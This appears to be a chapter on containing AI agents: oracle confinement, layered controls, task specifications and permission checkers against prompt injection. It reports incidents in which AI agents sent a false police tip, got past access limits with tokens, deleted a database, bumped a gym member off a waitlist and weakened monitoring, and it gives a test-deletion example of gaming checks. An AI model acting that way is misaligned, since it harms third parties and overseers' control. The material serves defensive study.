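In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined this problem for an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They considered various ways of controlling one and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

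The harm a sealed AI system can do depends largely on which answers it is allowed to give. Suppose a coastal town asks one which of eight flood barriers to build. Engineers have designed and checked all eight, and the system can return only a number from 1 to 8, which carries three bits of information. The most harm it can do is to pick the worst barrier on the list. If all eight would hold back the sea, a bad answer wastes money. But three bits are enough to pick a barrier that would collapse, so the engineers should leave any such barrier off the list.

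Now suppose the system writes a 500-word report instead. At six characters per word and eight bits per character, the report can carry up to 24,000 bits. Most of the 2^24,000 possible messages of that length are gibberish, but nobody could check all the readable ones beforehand. The report might describe a ninth barrier that is cheaper and stronger than the others, but it might also contain a subtle miscalculation or a persuasive argument for giving the system control of the pumps. The town's safety now depends on how well people evaluate what they read.

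Even the eight-answer channel can convey more than three bits per question. If the system can also decline to answer, it has nine options and can convey about 3.17 bits. If it can choose when to answer, the timing could convey more, so the harness should release every answer at a fixed time. Over a thousand questions, even three bits per answer add up to 3,000 bits, and earlier answers may influence what people ask next.

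Alfonseca and colleagues cite Roman Yampolskiy's proposal to limit a confined AI to yes-or-no answers as a defence against manipulation. As evidence that manipulation is a danger, they cite an experiment in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting him out. He succeeded more than once, but very few people took part and the conversations were not published. The experiment is evidence that persuasion can work, but it can't be used to estimate how often it would.

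An answer can also do damage without manipulation. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle considers the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about them as the person asking does. If it doesn't, people have to foresee the effects of ideas that no human could have invented. This is manageable for eight barriers that engineers have already studied, but it may not be for a new virus treatment or financial system.

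*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes two designs to deal with manipulation. One limits how much information the oracle can transmit, like the eight-answer channel. The other, the "counterfactual oracle", is rewarded only for answers that are hidden from everyone. An automatic process sometimes hides an answer and later scores it against what actually happened, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers.

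This could work for a forecast of next month's rainfall, which the process can score without anyone having read it. It is much less useful for designing a barrier, because no later event will show whether an unread design was good. It also depends on training the system to care only about this reward, which developers don't know how to guarantee.

### How much layers can hold

Since no single barrier is perfect, an engineer might add more of them. Turchin (2021) developed this idea in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, using a nuclear power plant as his model. He grouped more than 50 measures into four levels: safe design, limits on the system's abilities with automatic cut-offs, isolation from the outside world, and last-resort ways to stop a system that has escaped. He thinks these measures could have a relatively high probability of containing a human-level AI but may not contain a superintelligent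 one, so he would use them to prevent a confined system from improving itself to that point.

The estimate for human-level AI assumes that the layers of containment fail independently. If four layers each fail one time in ten, independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. But if there is also a 1% chance that something defeats every layer at once, such as the system persuading an administrator to disable them all, the overall risk is about 1%, a hundred times higher. A more intelligent system would presumably be better at finding a shared weakness, so layers that work well now could fail together later.

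Turchin expects any confinement to fail eventually, so he recommends using the most capable systems only a limited number of times. If, for illustration, each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, the chance of getting through 1,000 answers without one is about 90%. The plan makes some sense for an oracle that people consult about a few major scientific problems, but AI companies use their systems far more often. At the same error rate, the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned in 2026 would contain about 48,000 disastrous errors.

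He also claims that an oracle with an IQ of 100 would pose no danger to the world as a whole even if people ran it a billion times. This is doubtful if the runs can communicate, because a billion people of average intelligence working together could do a great deal that none could do alone.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished "capability control", which limits what an AI can do, from "motivation selection", which shapes what it tries to do. Confinement is a form of capability control, and Bostrom recommends it only as a supplement to alignment, the work of giving an AI goals that people can accept. Turchin agrees. Their position seems right for a superintelligent system, because sooner or later people will use its output or make a mistake with the enclosure, and what happens then depends on the system's goals. But nobody can yet verify those goals,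 so developers have to rely on confinement more than Bostrom would like.

### Agents now in use

These arguments do not explain the laboratory incidents of 2026. Anthropic's test machines, for example, had an open internet connection. The arguments also have little bearing on robot cells, since a fence doesn't depend on predicting what the robot's program will do.

These arguments give buyers a reason to distrust a vendor who claims that its scanner blocks every harmful script and lets every harmless one through. No scanner can do this for scripts in general. A buyer should ask whether the scanner blocks scripts it cannot classify or lets them through, and how often it makes a mistake by doing so.

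The output problem is the hardest for coding agents to avoid. Code can be very long, and other computers run it without anyone reading it first. A company can't limit an agent to eight permitted answers and still have it write code. It can rely on the tests and reviews that Timothy Lee recommends, but these work much better for some requests than for others. If the company asks an agent to make a function faster without changing its results, a tester can compare the old and new results on thousands of inputs. If it asks the agent to "improve the payment page", the tester has no clear standard for what should stay the same.

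## Writing a task exactly

"Improve the payment page" is a much better request when it includes what has to change and what has to stay the same. A complete task specification has about seven parts. The table below shows how the hotel-booking company could fill them in for an agent that works on a copy of its website. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave.

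| Part | Example | Nearest item from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The page loads in under two seconds on the test phones | The sub-goals the model may pursue |
| Targets | In scope: the payment page's code. Out of scope: the refund code and the live site | No separate item |
| Allowed means | Edit files, run tests, install packages from an approved list | Allowed tools, and constraints on each tool |
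| Forbidden side effects | No change to what guests pay or which payments the site refuses | Acceptable side effects |
| Budget and deadline | £40 of computing time, by 6 p.m. on Friday | Maximum cost and latest time |
| Stopping conditions | Stop on reaching the goal, at the deadline or when the supervisor says so | A shutdown timer and stop-work requests |
| When blocked or unsure | Undo unfinished changes, describe the obstacle and ask | Tell the user and seek approval |

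The fourth row rules out speeding up the page by removing its fraud check, because the site would then accept some payments it used to refuse.

OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree on a "scope of autonomy" before the model acts on its own. The model should keep to that scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI suggests recording the scope as a short form with fields for tools, time, cost and other details. Software can check the time and cost fairly easily, but it can't easily check the free-text field, where most of the difficult instructions would end up.

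The suggested form has no field for targets, although a user could list them under each tool's constraints. A separate field would be better because an agent with permission to use a web browser must still be told which sites it may use. Anthropic's prompts in the July incidents set no limit on where the model could search.

OpenAI also asks for the side effects that the user accepts, whereas the table lists the ones that the company forbids. OpenAI's approach is usually safer, because a forgotten item gives the agent too little freedom rather than too much. But nobody can list every acceptable effect, since even a web search leaves a record on someone's server. A practical specification probably needs a short list of forbidden effects and an instruction to ask about any other lasting effect.

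Some of OpenAI's requirements go beyond those in the table. If an agent delegates work, every sub-agent must stay within the same scope. Agents must not hack, deceive or acquire resources unless the instructions explicitly authorise it.

The model can also draft the scope. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model replies with the dates, the area for the hotel, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings. It then waits for corrections. The user doesn't have to think of everything in advance, but this only works if they read the reply.

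OpenAI's Model Spec describes intended behaviour, so it isn't evidence of what the models do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually aims for behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, and that training can't cover every situation that comes up in real use.

### Rules in mathematical form

English leaves room for interpretation, so some researchers write rules in a formal language that a computer can check. Temporal logic, for example, adds ideas such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. With G for "at every step" and ¬ for "not", the rule "never submit the form" is:

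G ¬submit

A monitoring program can check this by reading the agent's actions in order. If the agent opens the page, types a name and submits the form, it breaks the rule at the third step, and nothing it does later can repair that. The company could instead allow submission after approval:

¬submit W approve

Here W means that the left side has to stay true until the right side becomes true, which may never happen.

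However long an agent has worked without finishing, you can't show that it has broken a rule such as "eventually finish the report", because it might still finish later. This is a good reason to give every task a deadline.

The logic is exact, but someone still has to decide which events count as "submit". A monitor that looks for clicks on a button labelled "Submit" will miss clicks on a button labelled "Continue" that also sends the form.

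Sometimes a company can't avoid all risk without stopping work altogether. It can then use a constrained objective, which sets a limit on the average harm:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the reward for useful work, C measures whatever the company wants to avoid, E is the average over everything that might happen, and d is the limit. Suppose a careful method completes 80 tasks a day with an average of 0.002 wrongly submitted forms, and a faster method completes 100 with an average of 0.05. If d is 0.01, the faster method breaks the limit when used every day. But the agent does best by choosing the faster method at random on one day in six and the careful one otherwise. It then completes about 83 tasks a day by making, on average, exactly as many wrong submissions as the limit allows.

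An average can also obscure the possibility of a disastrous loss. A guaranteed loss of £10 has the same expected cost as a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £10,000. A small company that could survive losing £10 but not £10,000 would need a separate limit on its worst possible loss.

Both of these methods require someone to name the bad outcome in advance. A side-effect penalty is an attempt to cover outcomes that nobody has named:

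maximise R − λD

D measures how much the agent changes apart from the goal, and λ sets the penalty for each change. Suppose D counts the other people's records the agent alters. If a task is worth 10 points and the agent can do it by altering one stranger's record, the total is 10 − λ. The agent still gains 6 points if λ is 4, but if λ is 12 it loses 2 and would do better to leave the task undone. The higher penalty would also stop it from carrying out a legitimate request to cancel a booking that two people share.

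The result depends on what the agent's changes are compared with. If D counts every difference from the starting state, the agent gains by preventing other customers from changing their own bookings. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They still have to decide which changes matter, since one altered bank detail can do more harm than a thousand new lines in a log.

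Someone who gives Codex a task can't set λ. Constrained objectives and side-effect penalties mostly apply when developers train a system or build a program that plans its actions. Temporal-logic rules are easier to add to an existing agent, because software can check the agent's actions against them without changing the model.

### Proving that a system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, calls for a mathematical argument that a system will keep to its specification, rather than only checking its actions as they occur. This requires a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check.

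The booking company could do this for refunds. Its world model might have two numbers for each booking: P, the amount the guest paid, and r, the amount refunded so far. The specification G (r ≤ P) means that no guest ever gets back more than they paid. A small program between the agent and the payment system approves a refund of x only if r + x ≤ P. The rule holds at the start, when r is 0, and every approved refund keeps it true, so it always holds, whatever the agent requests.

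The proof guarantees nothing if the world model is wrong. For example, this model leaves out the possibility that the payment system sends a refund twice after losing its connection. The specification also allows the agent to refund a guest who enjoyed the stay and never asked for money back.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency built its Safeguarded AI programme around the same three parts and announced £59 million for it in 2024. The programme aimed to develop "gatekeepers" for practical uses such as running an electricity grid. This seems a sensible place to start, because engineers have good mathematical models of power lines, while nobody has a comparable model of what people will do with an agent's messages.

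### Why specifications have gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, extra clauses cost money to negotiate, and courts can't check some of the things that matter to the parties.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for reasons similar to those that make contracts incomplete. In one example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and has no instruction about a vase in the way. A human worker's contract probably doesn't mention the vase either, but the worker would walk around it because law and custom fill the gaps in the contract. They don't fill the gaps in the robot's reward.

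Language models have narrowed this difference since 2018. They have learned many ordinary customs from human writing, so an agent asked to book a hotel in London will usually avoid London, Ontario without being told. The remaining gaps may be harder to find, because after an agent has filled in a hundred unstated details correctly, its user has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

Some gaps also lead to specification gaming, which Anthropic links to training that rewards models for behaving in particular ways. In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat circled, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

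Mistakes in training can affect later tasks. Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* reports that Anthropic partly blames reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds, for the cases it reported in October 2026. If a workaround earns a reward by mistake, Claude may learn to use it elsewhere. Later users then have to write instructions that counter a habit they don't know about. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that encourage such workarounds.

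### Two instructions about forms

In two of the October cases, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted forms on real websites. Only one of the two instructions mentioned forms.

In the first case, the model had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Clubic reports that Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create an account, enter personal data or buy anything. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a tip form for the Philadelphia police. Claude sent a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank.

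The tip broke none of the four rules. Those rules cover common ways of getting into trouble online, but they leave out the people who would read whatever the agent sent. The task may also have made a false statement seem harmless, because its purpose was to produce examples. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was creating example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

The police department's system flagged the tip as spam on 18 July, and nobody forwarded it to the crime centre. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The department called the two-month delay unacceptable and said its own safeguards didn't make the false tip any less serious. That seems fair, because the spam filter wasn't part of Anthropic's precautions.

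Under OpenAI's rules, a model should act as if its side effects are real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if it is probably in a test. A model that followed this rule would have had to treat the tip as one a detective might read. The rule might not have prevented the July incidents, though, because Anthropic had told those models they were in a simulation.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* confirms that the other case was a separate run. Anthropic had told the model to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

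To follow this instruction, the agent has to predict what the website will do next. After a customer clicks "Continue", one shop shows an order summary and another charges the customer. A person new to the site could easily place an order by mistake once. Repeated submissions of the same form would be harder to excuse, because the first should have shown the agent that there was no further page.

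Most of the October cases involved persistence more than forms. Persistence is Anthropic's term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where someone had taken a photo. It tried to use a local government's property map but couldn't click the links as a person would, so it used access tokens to query the map's server directly. The data was public, but the government charged a fee for it.

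The "when blocked" part of a specification matters because many of these tasks were unclear or impossible. If the only acceptable result is a correct location, an agent has nothing to gain from stopping when it gets stuck. The instructions should say that an honest report of failure is acceptable, and the scoring should accept one too.

### Rewriting the instruction

The obvious repair to the tip-form instruction is to add "Do not submit any forms." But a search box is usually a form too, so the agent could no longer look up a book in a library catalogue. It also might not know which click submits a form, which was the problem in the second case. A better draft might be:

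> You may read pages, follow links and use search boxes. If you type into any other field, do not press any button on that page, whatever you expect the button to do. Treat every website as real. If a task needs a forbidden step, write "not completed", give the reason and go on to the next page. "Not completed" is an acceptable result.

Anyone can try this draft on paper by imagining pages that the agent might come across:

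- **The police tip form.** The agent can write a tip but can't press the button to send it.
- **A library catalogue.** The search works normally.
- **A form spread over five pages.** The agent has to stop after the first page. This is safe, but the other four pages go untested.
- **A form that saves each answer as the user types.** The draft fails, because the website receives the text before anyone presses a button.

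Given the last result, the rule should be stricter and simpler: "Do not type into any field except a search box." The agent then can't practise filling in forms on live sites, so the tester has to provide saved copies of those pages.

Even this version has a gap, because on some websites following a link casts a vote or reports another user's post. The tester could add a sentence about such links, but somebody would soon think of another exception. At this point, restricting the agent's tools is probably better than continuing to edit the instruction. After its review, Anthropic heavily restricted what some of its web tools can do, according to Engadget.

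Imagining pages can reveal gaps in the wording but can't show whether a model will follow the new instruction. To find that out, the tester would have to run the old and new instructions many times on saved copies of the same pages. If the new instruction produced no wrong submissions in 300 independent runs, the tester could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without an error. The tester should also count how many legitimate tasks the agent now leaves undone, because an instruction that stopped the agent from submitting anything would also produce no wrong submissions.

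### A place in a gym class

Sometimes the harm is part of the request. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* retells an Australian news report about a man named Andrew who used Claude, through the agent software OpenClaw, to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software that let it book further ahead than the gym normally allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, and the agent removed someone ahead of him. He asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't.

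Usually, nobody can move up a waiting list unless someone else moves down or leaves. Andrew may have been hoping for a legitimate way to get priority, but his request didn't rule out pushing in. Even if he had asked the agent to remove the other person, he had no right to authorise it. A specification therefore has to include limits set by people other than the user, in this case the gym and its members. Similarly, OpenAI asks its models to favour approaches that cause little disruption to "non-users" as well as users.

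The TechRadar article suggests adding a sentence that restricts the agent to "the normal options available to an ordinary user", prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities or altering another person's booking, and requires the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible. This is quite a good instruction, because limiting the agent to an ordinary user's options excludes many tricks that nobody could list. It would have ruled out both the early booking and the change to the waiting list. The article doesn't report any test of the instruction.

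The article also argues that agents cheat because nobody has told them what counts as cheating. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent at PocketOS had a written rule against destructive commands, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had an instruction to stop before the final submission.

### How much better wording helps

In an opinion piece for IT-Online, the researcher Jacqui Muller cites a 2026 study by Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh on coding agents and malicious instructions. Roshan and Nagesh strengthened the security prompts that tell the agents how to respond to attacks. The success rate of attacks made in a single message then fell from 19.48% to 2.60%, but the rate for attacks spread over several exchanges fell only from 75% to 46.88%.

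In the first result, the stronger prompts stopped nearly seven in eight of the attacks that had previously worked, which is a large improvement. But an agent that still fails against almost half of the longer attacks needs other protection, because an attacker who can start again after each failure will probably get through within a few attempts.

The percentages also suggest that the tests were small. They match a drop from 15 to 2 successes in 77 single-message attacks, and from 24 to 15 in 32 longer ones, although larger samples could give the same percentages. If there were only 32 longer attacks, a measured rate of 47% would be compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 64%.

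The study is also about attackers, who choose their words to defeat the prompt, whereas nobody was trying to trick Claude into sending a false tip. Clearer wording could help more in ordinary work, where an agent has no opponent, or less if the main problem is a trained habit of finishing the task regardless of the consequences.

Muller cites a much bigger effect from OpenAI's analysis of the Hugging Face attack. In cybersecurity tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the harness (the software around the model) and system prompt (the standing instructions) from the public version of ChatGPT. Because both the harness and the prompt changed, this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the prompt. A fair test of wording would keep the model, tools and tasks the same and change only the instructions.

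### Exact rules and judgement

In its 2026 post, OpenAI argues that even if every set of rules has gaps, a capable model should not just be given a broad purpose and left to work out the rest. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is a right answer. But being "helpful and safe" involves trade-offs that reasonable people disagree about, and a model given only that instruction would decide them all itself. Written rules let other people inspect and criticise the choices. They also help when the model can't see the user's full situation or what other safeguards exist.

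OpenAI compares its rules to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs interpretation. It accepts that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters and that trust in more autonomous systems will increasingly depend on skills such as respecting the agreed scope and avoiding bad surprises.

Both sides of this argument seem right about different parts of a task. Exact rules work best for targets, spending, deadlines and irreversible actions, because a person or a program can check whether the agent followed them. Stated intent works better for the quality of the result, as in Drexler's example of translation.

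It also helps to give the reason for a rule. "Do not type into forms, because real people may read what you send" gives the agent a basis for avoiding a link that casts a vote, which the rule alone doesn't cover. But an agent might also use the reason to excuse breaking the rule, by deciding that a particular form is only an exercise that no real person will read. Judgement can loosen important limits in this way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that two coding agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring safeguards.

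A sensible arrangement would therefore let the agent use the reason for a rule only to become more cautious. If the reason seems to cover something the rule leaves out, the agent should stop and ask. If the rule seems pointless in a given case, the agent should still follow it and report the problem. This fits OpenAI's requirement that a model stay strictly within its scope until the user or developer changes it.

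Such an agent would ask more questions, and someone has to be available to answer them. If 50 agents each stop to ask a question four times a day, their supervisor gets 200 requests, which brings back the problem of approving requests out of habit. During an overnight run there may be nobody to ask, so the agent should skip the part it is unsure about and continue with the rest.

An instruction can be less exact if mistakes are easy to reverse. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, and the model suggests archiving them instead. If the model archives the wrong emails, the user can get them back in a few minutes. Andrew's agent had no way to restore the other person's place on the waiting list, so it needed a much clearer rule before it acted.

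## Setting and enforcing permissions

A permission check can stop a harmful action even when the instruction was badly written or the model didn't follow it. The system checks each tool request separately, after the model produces it and before it is executed.

Suppose the hotel-booking company asks an agent to update a library, a package of ready-made code that its website uses to handle dates. The agent has changed its own copy of the site's code and now needs to send the changes to the repository, the developers' shared store for that code.

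### From request to action

The model produces a request to push (send) the changes to "update-dates", a branch of the repository set aside for this job. The harness passes the request to a policy checker, a program that runs outside both the model and the sandbox. The checker compares the request with a list of permissions, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person.

If the checker allows the push, a credential service issues a key that expires within minutes and works only for that push. Software outside the sandbox attaches the key to the request, so the agent never holds it. If the checker refuses, the harness gives the model the reason, and the agent can try something else.

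The harness then writes a log entry, which should record the agent, the person it works for, the action, the target, the rule applied, any human approver and the result. The harness should log refusals too, because a series of them may mean the agent is straying from its task or the list lacks something the agent needs.

Each permission has four parts:

- **Subject:** the agent working on this job
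- **Action:** push changes
- **Resource:** the "update-dates" branch of the website's repository
- **Condition:** the site's tests have passed, and it is before 6 p.m. on Friday

Without the deadline, the permission would outlast the job. If the resource were just "repositories", the agent could also change the payroll system.

The checker can be an ordinary program with fixed rules, so a persuasive web page has no effect on its decisions. But it can apply those rules only to the information in the request. A request to run a script called "update" contains very little information about what the script will do, so the agent also needs a sandbox.

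### Updating one library

The company could write this permission list for the job. Every permission belongs to the same agent and expires at the same deadline, and the checker blocks anything that isn't on the list.

| Action | Resource | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The website's repository | None |
| Edit | The agent's own copy of the code | Not the files that control how the site goes live |
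| Download | The date library, from the company's package store | Version 4.2 only |
| Run | The site's tests | Inside the sandbox |
| Push | The "update-dates" branch | The tests have passed |
| Merge | The main branch, which the live site uses | A developer approves this exact change |

During the job, the agent proposes six actions:

| Proposed action | Decision | Is it wanted? |
|---|---|---|
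| Read the file that lists the site's libraries | Allow | Yes |
| Download version 4.2 of the date library | Allow | Yes |
| Download a time-zone package that version 4.2 needs | Refuse | Yes |
| Read the payroll repository to see how colleagues made the same update | Refuse | No |
| Merge the finished update into the main branch | Ask a developer | Yes, if the update works |
| Delete a failing test so that the remaining tests pass | Allow | No |

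The time-zone package is refused because the list omits it by mistake. The agent can't finish without it, so someone has to add it.

Deleting the test is a more serious problem. The agent is allowed to edit the code, including the tests, and deleting the test meets the condition for pushing. The company could forbid changes to tests, but some updates require them, for example when the new library renames a function. A better condition would require the original tests to pass, using a copy that the agent can't edit. If a test needs changing, the push fails and a developer decides what to do.

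### More access than the job needs

Let G be the set of permissions that someone grants an agent, and N the set that its task needs. Its excess authority is everything in G that is not in N:

excess authority = G \ N

The reverse, N \ G, is what the agent needs but lacks, which in the example includes the time-zone package. Least privilege means making the excess as small as possible while still granting everything the agent needs.

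It is difficult to give an agent only the permissions it needs, because nobody knows exactly what those are until the job is done, and part of an agent's value is that it finds its own way through a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this tempts developers to grant a wide range of tools and credentials at the start. It recommends limits at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what details the request contains, how much data returns to the model, and what a sub-agent receives.

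The PocketOS deletion, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to 24 April 2026, shows how far an agent's permissions can exceed its task. The agent's job was in the staging environment. According to Railway, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, the broadest kind Railway offers.

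Afterwards, Crane called for tokens whose access customers could restrict. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already had them, including tokens for a single project or environment, but admitted that its interface didn't make the right choice obvious. Both companies could have prevented the loss. PocketOS had a token with far too much access on a machine its agent could search, and Railway made that kind of token the easiest to create.

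The written rule was narrower than Farrant's account suggests. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the model's later explanation, in which the rule prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting a storage volume at Railway isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover the deletion. The deletion still clearly went against the rule's purpose, and the model described it as a violation.

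The model also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, a limit that a narrower token would have enforced.

Agents also tend to use excess authority when they have it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents choose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do. This choice was common among mainstream models, and became more common when the weaker tool temporarily failed. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little after such failures. The agent at PocketOS also used the token after hitting an obstacle.

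Training can make an agent less likely to use authority its task doesn't need. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to avoid this, and such errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79% on new tasks. This result comes from a selected training run, so a typical run might do worse. Tu and Tu say that training doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxes.

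### Who writes the list

A person can write the list by hand, as in the library example. This works well for a job that recurs every week, because the company can correct the list once and reuse it, but badly for an assistant that gets 50 different requests a day.

Companies have usually dealt with varied work by assigning permissions to roles. Every developer gets the permissions a developer might need during the year, and an agent doing a developer's work gets the same ones. Any one task uses only a small part of these permissions, so the agent has far more than it needs.

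*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares role-based and task-based limits using tasks from an invented company with six departments. It weights 15 possible permissions by risk, with the riskiest counting three times as much as the safest. Compared with granting all 15, limiting agents to their department's role reduced weighted exposure by 27.9%. The reduction was 84.4% when a small language model also read each task and predicted the permissions it required.

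But 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The exposure measure counts those mistakes as improvements, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. A general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld needed permissions from only 11% of tasks but gave unnecessary ones to more of them. Before the experiments, Noyan had required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and had set a minimum for precision. Neither model met both requirements. The test also used only 100 tasks. It is good evidence that roles are too broad for agents, but weaker evidence that companies can already replace roles.

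An earlier system, Conseca, has a model write the whole policy for each request (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025, *Contextual Agent Security*). The model receives the request and some information that the developer trusts, such as folder names and colleagues' addresses. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, because an attacker could have put instructions in them (indirect prompt injection). An ordinary program then enforces the policy.

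For example, suppose Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send emails from Alice to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent", and it forbids the agent from deleting any email. This stops some harmful actions, but it would also block a reply to an urgent email with the subject "Server down".

In a small test of 20 office tasks, the agent completed an average of 14.0 over five trials with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. With a fixed rule against all changes, it completed none. With a fixed rule against deletion alone, it completed 12.2, but the rule didn't stop it from obeying a message in the inbox that told it to forward emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Some of the tasks lost under Conseca failed because its policy blocked a step that wasn't strictly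 necessary, such as creating an empty file first, and the agent couldn't find another way.

The model that writes Conseca's policy can't read the emails, so it can't foresee what a request like "do what my manager's email asks" will require. Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), tries to solve this by updating the policy during the job.

Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool when its inputs meet certain conditions. The checker applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks anything that no rule covers. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of tool requests that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

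A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Without approval, the new policy must not allow anything that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that can settle this sort of logical question exactly, compares the two policies.

Suppose Alice's to-do list, which arrives by email, tells the agent to summarise her recent messages and post the summary to her on Slack, a chat service. The first policy only lets the agent find that email, so adding the tools for reading other messages and posting to Slack needs approval. Once the agent learns Alice's Slack name, narrowing the policy to allow posts only to her needs no approval. If one of her messages contains an instruction to forward her inbox to a stranger, it might fool a model into proposing that permission, but the solver would detect that this expands the policy.

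Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as much legitimate work as before.

These results came from a configuration that approved every expansion automatically, as a careless user might, so they don't test the rule that an expansion needs approval. They do show that model-written policies block most of the test attacks. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

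The agent in the main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models gain less because they resist more attacks on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. Progent also can't stop a harmful action that its policy allows. If an attacker persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product over another, the agent's permissions may still allow the purchase.

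### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails, documents or web pages. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a tool request that would send private data to the wrong person.

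If the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of meeting notes, the program has three steps: find the notes, summarise them and send the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes might distort the summary, but it can't add a fourth step. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

That is a fairly minor drawback for tasks with predictable steps. The library update would be harder, because the agent has to read the error messages before it can decide what to edit. A program written in advance can include choices ("if the tests fail, try this"), but only for outcomes that the planning model accounted for.

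CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that text one agent had treated as untrusted could reach another as part of its instructions, so the group broke CaMeL's rules even though each agent followed them. Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data.

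In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with the separate channels. Attacks therefore rarely exploited the weakness in this benchmark, but an attacker who knew about it might do so more often. The extra protection reduced useful work, though only slightly for the strongest models.

### Passing permissions to a sub-agent

An agent often gives part of its job to another agent. The sub-agent should be able to do only what its parent could do:

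A(P_child) ⊆ A(P_parent)

Progent compares an old policy with a new one in the same way. A sub-agent with the same permissions as its parent satisfies the rule, but least privilege usually requires giving it far fewer. If the library agent asks a sub-agent to run the tests, the sub-agent needs permission to read the code and run the tests in the sandbox, but not to push. Its permissions should end when its parent's do.

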